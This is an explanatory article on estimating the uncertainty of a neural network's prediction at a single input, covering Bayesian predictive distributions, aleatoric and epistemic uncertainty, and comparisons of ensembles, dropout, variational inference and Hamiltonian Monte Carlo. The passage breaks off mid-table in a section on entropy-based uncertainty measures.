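# Uncertainty of a neural network's prediction at a single test input

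## What it means to ask about one prediction

Uncertainty quantification for neural networks is the study of how far users can trust a trained network's outputs. Developers usually report accuracy, which describes a network's performance over a collection of inputs. Pointwise uncertainty is an estimate of how uncertain a prediction is at a single test input, written x* in the technical literature. Research on it dates back to the early 1990s and grew as networks moved into medicine and driving, where one wrong answer can do a lot of harm.

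Suppose a hospital has a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, and it gets 92% of its test photographs right. It then classifies a new patient's photograph as benign. The 92% is an average over the test set. The classifier would reach the same score if it were right on 97% of the common lesions that make up nine tenths of the set and on 47% of the unusual ones that make up the rest, which is worse than tossing a coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also use medical diagnosis to argue that a patient cares about the reliability of her own result and cares little about the average. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, add that a low average error gives no assurance once new data differ from the old.

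### From scores to a predictive distribution

A network is a function with adjustable coefficients, its weights. Goan and Fookes (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe the basic form: each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, passes the result through a simple non-linear function and hands it to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, w, until the outputs fit the training data, D. In a classifier the last layer produces one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores s_1 to s_C into probabilities:

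p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_C))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The probabilities are positive and add up to one for any input, so even a photograph of a carpet would be assigned probabilities of "benign" and "malignant". The formula doesn't guarantee that a class with probability 0.66 is correct 66% of the time. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that EfficientNet, a well-known image classifier, misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall" with probabilities of 83% and 88%.

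Softmax also leaves out any doubt about the weights themselves. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data about equally well and then disagree on new inputs. The Bayesian approach keeps all of them in play. It starts from a prior, p(w), which says how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the likelihood, p(D | w), which says how well that setting accounts for the training data. After rescaling so that the total is one, the product is the posterior, p(w | D). The prediction at x* is then an average over the posterior:

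p(y | x*, D) = ∫ p(y | x*, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the predictive distribution. It averages the probability that each possible network gives to the answer y, weighted by how plausible that network is. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so practical methods replace it with an average over a few members, each of which is one network or one draw of the weights.

Averaging the members' predictions hides whether they disagree. If one member predicts a 0.95 chance of malignancy and an equally plausible one predicts 0.05, the predictive distribution gives 0.5. It also gives 0.5 if both members predict 0.5. A doctor would probably want to know which of these had happened.

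### Three quantities that share a name

"How uncertain is this prediction?" can mean at least three things, and they can come apart at the same input.

One kind of uncertainty is the spread of the true outcome. Suppose 30% of all lesions that would produce exactly this photograph are malignant. Even a perfect classifier that sees only the photograph could do no better than assign a 30% chance of malignancy.

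Another kind of uncertainty is ignorance about the model, meaning how widely the plausible networks differ at x*. This depends on the training data and the choice of network, and more than one number can summarise it.

Then there is the chance that the answer the network actually gave is wrong. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) defines this as the pointwise risk, where ĝ is the trained classifier and Y the true class:

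R(x*) = P(ĝ(X) ≠ Y | X = x*)

The risk is the sum of the Bayes risk, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier at x*, and the excess risk, which is the additional error of the actual classifier. For the lesion above, the Bayes risk is 0.3. If the network predicts "benign", its risk is 0.3 and the excess is zero. If it predicts "malignant", its risk is 0.7, of which 0.4 is excess.

This calculation does not involve disagreement between networks. Every plausible network might predict "malignant", perhaps because of a systematic labelling error in the training set, and still have a 70% chance of being wrong. Or the networks might disagree widely while their average gives the best answer. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification* and *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) both treat the excess risk as a measure of the model's epistemic uncertainty. This is reasonable as a definition,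 but the excess risk depends on the true probabilities at x*, which a user does not have. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) instead averages the excess risk over the posterior, so the result is only as accurate as the posterior.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that, under certain assumptions, a model's own predictive uncertainty is the best estimate, by squared error, of the loss the model will incur. But "best" is judged by the model's own probabilities. If those are wrong, the estimate can be far off, and nothing inside the model will reveal the error. They conclude that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign that a model can be trusted, and that someone has to check the model against outside data.

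### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The standard vocabulary distinguishes only two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more data of the same kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili should give each answer a 50% probability in both cases, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word and not about the coin.

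A network's epistemic uncertainty often comes from sparse training data. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the example of a model trained on one cat and a hundred dogs. The model fails on many cats, and more photographs of cats would help.

The distinction between sources of uncertainty matters most when the user can choose what to do next. If the hospital can order another test, collect more photographs or pass the case to a specialist, it helps to know which of these could resolve the uncertainty. The source may make no difference when the network has to output a prediction immediately.

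The border between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding a feature to the input can separate classes that overlapped without it. A biopsy result might remove the 30% ambiguity in the photograph, so that ambiguity was irreducible only for a classifier restricted to photographs. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can fall on either side, depending on the model and the features.

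A more serious problem with "more data could reduce it" is that the effect depends on which data are added. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a toy problem with two possible inputs, A and B, and a hidden value fixed in advance by a single coin flip. At A, every label is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden value. At B, the label equals the hidden value. All the training data come from A, but the model must predict the label at B. Anyone who knew the hidden value would know that label, so none of the uncertainty at B is aleatoric. Yet no number of further examples from A reduces it, while a single example from B removes it.

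This is an extreme case, because real training sets seldom leave a region entirely empty. But Young also shows, for a version with noisy labels, that if only a small fraction η of the data comes from B, the uncertainty barely changes until the number of examples reaches the order of 1/η. If one in 10,000 of the hospital's photographs shows a particular kind of lesion, a few hundred more photographs from the same clinic will teach the network almost nothing about it. So it is only safe to say that more data could reduce the uncertainty if we also specify where the data would come from.

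### What a method can claim, and how to score it

Methods differ in what they claim about x*. Most give an estimate at that input without a guarantee. Others give a guarantee that holds on average over inputs. Conformal prediction, for instance, outputs a set of answers and guarantees marginal coverage, meaning that over random draws of patients, the set contains the truth with probability at least, say, 90%. Unusual lesions could still account for most of the misses. The patient would rather have conditional coverage, which is the same 90% at her own x*. Verification methods aim at a guarantee for every input in a neighbourhood T around x*, such as all photographs whose pixels each differ from hers by at most a fixed amount. A good estimate at x* does not provide this guarantee. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues,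 2018) gives the example of ten inputs that are each safe with probability 0.85. If they are independent, all ten are safe with probability 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 0.197. A network's outputs at neighbouring inputs are usually far from independent, so the joint probability would normally be higher, but it can never exceed the lowest individual probability.

A network is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right over many inputs. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Schulam and Saria cite Guo and colleagues, who found in 2017 that the softmax probabilities of large networks were not calibrated.

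AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well uncertainty ranks errors above correct answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. A network can be well calibrated and have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If the hospital's network attached 92% confidence to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated on its test set but have an AUROC of 0.5. Halving all the confidences of a well-calibrated network would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

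An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data, such as the carpet. Papers often use AUROC to measure how well an uncertainty score separates these inputs from ordinary ones, too. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, found that high uncertainty at a single input x* is not a reliable sign that x* is out-of-distribution. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on a mixture in which one image in five was a house number from another dataset. The house numbers were concentrated among the most uncertain images, but many ordinary CIFAR-10 images were there too, so a threshold strict enough to reject the house numbers would also have rejected many valid inputs. The estimated epistemic uncertainty rose together with the aleatoric uncertainty, so it did not clearly identify unfamiliar inputs either. Aldomà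 and colleagues argue for treating doubt about whether an input comes from the training distribution as a separate quantity, domain uncertainty, and for modelling the distribution of inputs directly.

### Where the word "pointwise" comes from

Goan and Fookes trace the idea of putting a probability distribution over a network's weights to an early paper that set out the principle but gave no practical way to compute the result. Denker and LeCun then provided a practical method, the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights. In 1992, David MacKay turned the approach into a working framework and used it to fit and compare models. In 1995, Radford Neal applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from the posterior. Other methods did not use the posterior. Schulam and Saria mention scores from 1992 based on whether the training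 data included examples similar to a new input, and a 1994 method by Bishop that flagged novel inputs.

The amount of computation they required held the Bayesian methods back, and much of the later work that Gillis and Trappenberg describe was a search for substitutes that required less. These included practical variational inference in 2011, Monte Carlo dropout in 2016 and deep ensembles in 2017. The words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" spread through machine learning at about the same time, largely through papers by Yarin Gal and his co-authors.

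"Pointwise" in this sense comes from research on verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves acceptably, where researchers wanted stronger guarantees than existing methods gave. In 2018 Cardelli and colleagues described Monte Carlo dropout as a way to compute "pointwise uncertainty estimates", which they contrasted with guarantees over a neighbourhood. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, called earlier approaches pointwise because they estimated uncertainty for one input at a time. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, defined the term as "i.e. for a specific test point x*", citing a 2018 paper by Smith and Gal on detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make the model err. *Adversarial Robustness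 Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) continued this work with guarantees over a whole set of inputs.

Other authors use "pointwise" in different senses. Schulam and Saria's "pointwise reliability" is close to the verification sense, since it also concerns individual predictions. Valdenegro-Toro uses "point-wise" for nearly the opposite, an output such as "dog" that comes with no uncertainty estimate.

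## Comparing the predictions of many networks

To see whether the members behind an averaged prediction disagree, someone has to obtain their separate predictions for x* and compare them. With M members, whose weights are w_1 to w_M, the predictive distribution is approximately

p(y | x*, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m p(y | x*, w_m)

and the spread of the M predictions around this average serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Each prediction costs one forward pass, which is one run of the input through a network. The methods differ mainly in where the members come from.

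### Five ways to obtain the members

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(w), and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. The usual choice is a mean-field Gaussian, which gives every weight its own bell curve, independent of all the others. Training has to find a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, so the number of parameters doubles. It does this by maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

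ELBO(q) = Σ_n E_q[log p(y_n | x_n, w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The sum is high when weights drawn from q fit the training examples well. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far q is from the prior. The ELBO also equals log p(D), which doesn't depend on q, minus the divergence between q and the posterior. Raising the ELBO therefore brings q closer to the posterior and doesn't require computing the posterior itself.

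Blundell and colleagues made this work with ordinary gradient training in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), and their method did about as well as dropout on handwritten digits. At test time, the user draws M sets of weights from q and runs a forward pass with each. Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) found that a few draws are enough to estimate the average ambiguity within each prediction, but estimating the disagreement between predictions takes many more, especially for images unlike the training data.

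Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a method for sampling from the posterior itself. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push and simulates how it slides over a landscape that is lower where the posterior is higher. After many small steps, the new position becomes a candidate sample, and an accept-or-reject test corrects for errors in the simulation. If the chain runs for long enough, its samples follow the true posterior. But every small step needs the gradient of the loss over the whole training set, so a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a related method that needs less computation. It uses small batches of data and added noise, but its samples are biased because it omits the accept-or-reject test.

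The Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained. The trained weights, ŵ, sit at a peak of the posterior, and near a peak the logarithm of the posterior looks like a parabola:

log p(w | D) ≈ log p(ŵ | D) − ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss (the negative log posterior) and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The exponential of this parabola is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹, so the weights can vary more in directions where the loss is flatter. For a network with ten million weights, H would have 10¹⁴ entries, so practical versions simplify it or cover only the last layer. Gillis and Trappenberg cite *Laplace Redux* (2021) for versions that scale to modern networks, and *laplax* (2025) introduces a software package for the method.

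To use the Laplace approximation at x*, the user can draw M sets of weights and run M forward passes. Alternatively, the user can treat the network as linear in its weights near ŵ. The variance of the output is then J H⁻¹ Jᵀ, where J holds the derivatives of the output at x* with respect to the weights. This "linearised" version requires one forward pass and computing J.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off units at random, each with probability p, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on, and showed that training with dropout can be seen as approximate Bayesian inference, with each random pattern of missing units acting as a draw of the weights. The user runs x* through the same network M times and gets M different predictions.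 This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, requires no further training if the network already uses dropout.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). The developer trains M networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and averages their predictions. The paper recommends training each network with a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the network outputs the true probabilities.

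| Method | What training produces | What runs at x* | Weights to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | A mean and a standard deviation for each weight | M draws, M forward passes | Twice one network |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | A chain of M sampled networks | M forward passes | M networks |
| Laplace approximation | One network, then its curvature matrix | M forward passes, or one plus derivatives | One network plus the matrix |
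| Monte Carlo dropout | One network, with dropout | M forward passes with random units off | One network |
| Deep ensemble | M separate networks | M forward passes | M networks |

### One solution or several

Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and Monte Carlo dropout usually describe the region around a single trained solution. A deep ensemble contains several trained solutions, and their predictions tend to differ more than those of networks drawn from one such region.

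The loss of a large network has many low regions, or modes, and training from a random start ends in one of them. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 paper by Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan for the leading explanation of why ensembles work, which is that separate random starts lead to different modes, and networks in different modes compute different functions. Networks from a single training run, or from the region around its solution, can have quite different weights and still make nearly the same predictions, so distance between weights is a poor guide to distance between predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the list of weights without changing the function.

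Suppose that either colour or outline alone is enough to separate the hospital's benign training photographs from the malignant ones. One training run might produce a network that relies on colour, and another a network that relies on outline. Small changes to the colour-based network leave it relying on colour, so a hundred networks sampled from the region around it would probably agree that a new lesion with a harmless colour and a suspicious outline is benign, and all hundred could be wrong. The outline-based network would classify the lesion as malignant.

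Zamyatin and colleagues compared disagreement under Monte Carlo dropout and in a deep ensemble, using ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their measure of disagreement is zero when all members give the same probabilities. On ordinary test images it averaged 0.022 for dropout and 0.037 for the ensemble. On photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had seen in training, it averaged 0.122 for dropout and 0.277 for the ensemble. The ensemble also separated house numbers from ordinary images better, with an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.884 for dropout and 0.893 for a single ordinary network. Dropout's higher disagreement on house numbers therefore did little to help distinguish them from ordinary images.

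### What Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed about the cheaper methods

A poor approximation of the posterior may still predict well, so good test scores don't show that a method has approximated it well. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, therefore used an enormous amount of computation to run HMC as a reference. They used a 20-layer network, 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images and 512 of Google's specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 small steps, and each step needed a gradient over all the images. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which left 720 networks. Including the discarded samples, this took about 61 million passes through the training data.

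They then compared the averaged predictions of methods that need less computation with those of HMC. In the table below, agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC predicted the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images, and is zero when the predictions are identical. SGHMC is SGLD with momentum, here with a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles.

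| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGHMC, cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

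Mean-field variational inference did worst of the methods that use several members, and the ensemble came close to SGLD. But the ensemble had 50 members, which many users would not have the resources for. The comparison also did not include Monte Carlo dropout or the Laplace approximation.

The experiment suggests that the modes are not entirely separate. If they were, one HMC chain would stay in the mode where it started, and several chains together would produce a wider range of predictions than any one of them. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with a statistic that compares the variance across chains with the variance within each chain and equals about 1 when a single chain captures the full variety of predictions. On CIFAR-10, it was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities. With the same total computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. So varied solutions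 seem to lie in connected regions that a sampler can move through, and a single Gaussian is too simple a shape to cover them. However, the chains still differed in some of the weights, and no test can prove that a chain has explored the whole posterior.

A more faithful approximation isn't always more useful. On artificially corrupted images, HMC was 70.9% accurate, while the deep ensemble was 77.0% accurate.

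### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Andrew Gordon Wilson disagrees in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. The predictive distribution is an integral over millions of dimensions, and in practice computing power limits its evaluation to about 10 to 100 points. Wilson treats choosing these points as a numerical integration problem, so it makes sense to choose good solutions from different parts of the posterior. Training from separate random starts supplies such solutions, whereas a hundred draws from one narrow Gaussian would be mostly redundant.

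An ensemble gives every member the same weight, 1/M, even though a broad mode may hold far more of the posterior than a narrow one. Random starts might reach broad modes more often, but not necessarily in proportion to their share of the posterior. Each member is also a single peak, so the ensemble leaves out the plausible network weights around it. MultiSWAG, a 2020 method that Gillis and Trappenberg describe, addresses this by fitting a Gaussian around each of several solutions.

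As an ensemble grows, its average prediction gets closer to the average over the networks that the training procedure produces. That average can differ from the posterior average because it depends on choices such as the learning rate and when to stop training, which aren't part of the posterior's definition. A longer HMC run, by contrast, gets closer to the posterior.

These objections are sound, but they rest on a theoretical ideal that the practical alternatives don't meet either. Mean-field variational inference is Bayesian by construction, yet its predictions were further from the HMC reference than the ensemble's, so whether a method counts as Bayesian is a poor guide to how well it approximates the Bayesian answer. Agreement and total variation both compare averaged predictions, though. Two methods could have the same average at x* while their individual networks disagree by very different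 amounts, so these results don't show that an ensemble's members disagree by the right amount.

### The prior and the dropout rate

The amount of disagreement also depends on settings the developer chooses, such as the prior in Bayesian methods. Goan and Fookes note that it is hard to specify a meaningful prior for the weights, since nobody knows what a particular weight ought to be. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero.

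A standard Gaussian prior on every weight can make a network's predictions vary far too widely before training. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units. Across networks drawn from this prior, the output has a standard deviation of about 1,000, while developers normally rescale the data to have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each weight's prior variance by the number of inputs to its layer corrects this.

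The choice of prior may matter less within a sensible range. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC performed well over a wide range of prior variances. Three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on film-review classification. The researchers suggest that a wide prior favours very confident networks, whose errors cancel when averaged. For some images, successive HMC samples gave the true class a probability near 1 and then near 0. But all these scores are averages over a test set. The prior has most influence where data are scarce, so it could still matter a great deal for an unusual x*.

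For Monte Carlo dropout, the corresponding setting is the dropout rate, p. Take an output that is a weighted sum of hidden units h_i, each of which stays on with probability 1 − p. Its variance is

V[f] = p(1 − p) Σ_i w_i² h_i²

With the weights held fixed, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces p(1 − p) from 0.25 to 0.09, which cuts the variance by nearly two thirds. (Retraining at the new rate would change the weights too.) The formula doesn't include the number of training examples. Foong and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Osband and colleagues that copying every training example leaves the dropout predictions unchanged. In a linear model, the uncertainty doesn't shrink even when the additional data are new, if the dropout rate and the regulariser (a penalty on large weights) stay the same. The Bayesian interpretation requires the developer to weaken the regulariser as the training set grows.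 If the developer leaves both settings at their defaults, the uncertainty estimate may have little to do with how much the network has learned.

### Gaps between clusters of training data

Suppose the hospital trains a small network to predict a drug dose from age, using records of young children and people over 70. The network has no training data near age 40, so its uncertainty should be higher for a 40-year-old patient than for patients in either group.

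Foong and colleagues proved that two of the most popular methods can't produce this pattern in a network with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is f(x) = Σ w_i ψ(a_i(x)) + b, where a_i(x) is the input to hidden unit i and ψ(a) = max(0, a). If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the first layer is fixed and the output weights vary independently, so their variances add up:

V[f(x)] = Σ_i V[w_i] ψ(a_i(x))² + V[b]

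Each term in the sum is flat at zero and then rises like a parabola. The sum is therefore convex, so its value in the gap is at most the larger of its values at the two ends. For a mean-field Gaussian, the first layer varies as well, and the limit is looser. Along certain lines through the input space, the variance in the gap is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends.

In the dosing example, suppose the developer rescales age so that the children are at −1, the older patients at +1 and the forty-year-old near 0. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 mg for both groups, its standard deviation for the forty-year-old can't exceed 1 mg with dropout, or √2 mg (about 1.4 mg) with a mean-field Gaussian. A different prior or a better optimiser would not raise these limits, because they follow from treating the weights as independent. Correlated weights could contribute negative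 terms to the sum and so allow a hump in uncertainty between the two groups.

HMC doesn't have this problem. Foong and colleagues compared it with variational inference and dropout on two clusters of points. They also included a Gaussian process, which allows exact inference and matches a Bayesian network of infinite width. HMC and the Gaussian process gave nearly identical results, with clearly higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. With variational inference and dropout, uncertainty was as low in the gap as next to the data.

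Deeper networks are more flexible. The same paper contains a proof that with two hidden layers both methods can represent any continuous pattern of uncertainty to any accuracy. But training didn't find these solutions. Along the line between the clusters, the standard deviation was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, and adding layers didn't help. Even when variational inference started from a solution with the right pattern, maximising the ELBO destroyed that pattern, so the training objective is at least part of the cause.

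Farquhar is more optimistic in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022). A three-layer mean-field network with 100 units per layer showed substantial uncertainty in a gap, though less than HMC. He tried a range of settings for the balance between the prior and the data and selected a suitable one, whereas Foong and colleagues had left that balance at its standard value. The two results are compatible. A deep mean-field network can be uncertain in the gap, but a user can't rely on this without knowing in advance what the answer should look like.

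The consequences can be serious if the uncertainty guides decisions, as in active learning, where it determines which examples people label next. Foong and colleagues tried this on 11,934 records from a ship's propulsion system. They started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the one the model was most uncertain about. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The errors for networks with one hidden layer were as follows:

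| Method | Error, choosing the most uncertain examples | Error, choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (exact inference) | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

For both approximate methods, variational inference and dropout, choosing the most uncertain examples worked much worse than choosing at random. Variational inference never picked an example from the clusters nearest the middle of the data. Dropout kept picking from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there didn't fall. With four hidden layers, both methods did about as well as random choice. The dataset was chosen because active learning was already known to fail on it, so the result shows how badly these methods can fail but is little evidence of how often they do.

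The Laplace approximation can keep the correlations between weights that the mean-field approach ignores. MacKay noticed in his early work that uncertainty grew away from the data only if he kept these correlations. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that on small networks the linearised version estimated uncertainty in gaps between training data much better than mean-field variational inference did. The full matrix of correlations is practical to compute only for small networks, and simplifying it may make the estimates in gaps worse again.

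### Members that share weights

Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard. The main complaint about deep ensembles is that they need a lot of computing resources, so several methods try to get the same effect from networks that share most of their weights.

BatchEnsemble, from 2020, keeps one weight matrix W for each layer and gives member i two short lists of multipliers, r_i and s_i. The member's own matrix is

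W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so that each weight is scaled by one number for its row and one for its column. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ten separate networks need ten million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1.02 million. The hardware can also process all the members together in one batch.

Zamyatin and colleagues found that the ensemble members barely differed. They trained every network on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, or passes through the training data, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The first three numeric columns are for ordinary test images, and the last is for images of house numbers.

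| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Disagreement | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | none | none |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.277 |

In a smaller test with four members and handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble members almost always chose the same class, even on unfamiliar images, and their weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction. The row-and-column scaling may explain this, because it can produce only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible sets of k separate matrices. This argument is suggestive at best, since a small set of weights could still contain very different functions, but the low measured disagreement is consistent with it.

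The original BatchEnsemble results were better. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale, since the original experiments used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs. Those experiments didn't measure disagreement, so it isn't known whether the larger versions had distinct members or were just better single networks. Efforts to push the members apart have had limited success. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that starting the multipliers in unrelated directions was no better than using the original method's simpler random signs. The developer also has to decide how far apart the members start. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) draws the multipliers from a Gaussian around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

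*probly* also covers the sub-ensemble, in which ten separate final layers share the rest of the network. If the shared part maps two different lesions to the same internal representation, each final layer must give the same answer for both, so comparing the ten answers can't reveal that the shared part fails to distinguish them.

None of these comparisons gives the methods equal amounts of computation. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each network had the same design and trained for the same number of epochs, so the deep ensemble used several times as much computation as the single network. A fairer comparison would use one larger network with the same total computation as the ensemble. In many settings such a network predicts about as well as an ensemble of smaller ones, but it doesn't provide a set of predictions to compare. An ensemble may still be worth the extra computation for someone who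 wants to measure disagreement at x* and not just get a better average.

### Disagreement in large networks

Larger networks may cause a different problem. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a case that is easy to analyse, where the measure of uncertainty is the disagreement between the average predictions of several deep ensembles. As the ensembles grow, their averages approach the same value, so this measure goes to zero even though the individual networks disagree as much as before. For example, if individual networks' probabilities at x* have a standard deviation of 0.3, averages over groups of nine have a standard deviation of 0.1.

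Kirsch demonstrated this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of increasing size, from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, their disagreement on house numbers shrank and became slightly less reliable for distinguishing house numbers from ordinary images. Part of the drop in disagreement may come from having fewer groups to compare, but disagreement also fell in a toy problem where the number of groups was fixed at ten.

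Kirsch also proposes, more speculatively, that a single wide network acts like an ensemble because each of its layers adds up the contributions of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree too much. To test this, he trained groups of ten networks of increasing width on handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed about the same while disagreement fell, both on digits and on pictures of clothing that the networks had never seen. Yet the AUROC for telling clothing from digits improved slightly. The scores shrank but kept their order, so a threshold for "too uncertain" chosen on a small network could accept nearly every input on a large one. Kirsch cites a 2024 study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which wider networks also became significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10.

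If the proposal is right, the hidden disagreement should be recoverable. Kirsch searched one wide digit classifier for ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified the training digits well. These ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width. This is consistent with the proposal but doesn't prove it, since the search rewarded subsets for being different. The sub-networks were also worse than the original network at detecting images of clothing when the total uncertainty of their averaged prediction was used. With large pre-trained image classifiers, Kirsch obtained the sub-models by removing a final averaging step. For one family of classifiers, the sub-models' disagreement identified misclassified images better than the original network's uncertainty did, but calibration was worse throughout.

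## Turning disagreement into a number

A hospital that wants to send its most doubtful cases to a specialist has to rank them, so it needs to reduce the M predictions for each photograph to a single number. The usual method produces two numbers, one for aleatoric and one for epistemic uncertainty, which add up to a total.

### Entropy and mutual information

For classification, the method starts from Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the classes:

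H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. For two classes, it is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when each has half. For C classes, the maximum is log₂ C bits.

Let p_m be the prediction of member m at x*, and p̄ the average of all M predictions. The total uncertainty is H(p̄). The argument for the aleatoric part, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets it out, is that if one network were known to be right, there would be no doubt left about the model, so the entropy of that network's prediction could only be aleatoric. Since nobody knows which network is right, the method takes the average entropy of the members. The epistemic part, I, is the remainder:

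I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) = (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

Writing out each divergence and averaging over the members gives the second form. In this form, I is the average divergence of the members from their average, so it is never negative and is zero when they all agree.

I is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. If one member is right, and each is equally likely to be, then I is the average number of bits that the true label would provide about which member is right. I can't exceed log₂ M, so with ten members, epistemic uncertainty is at most about 3.3 bits, even in a problem with 1,000 classes, where total uncertainty can reach almost 10 bits.

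Here are three pairs of members for the skin-lesion classifier, with all uncertainties in bits:

| Predictions (malignant, benign) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
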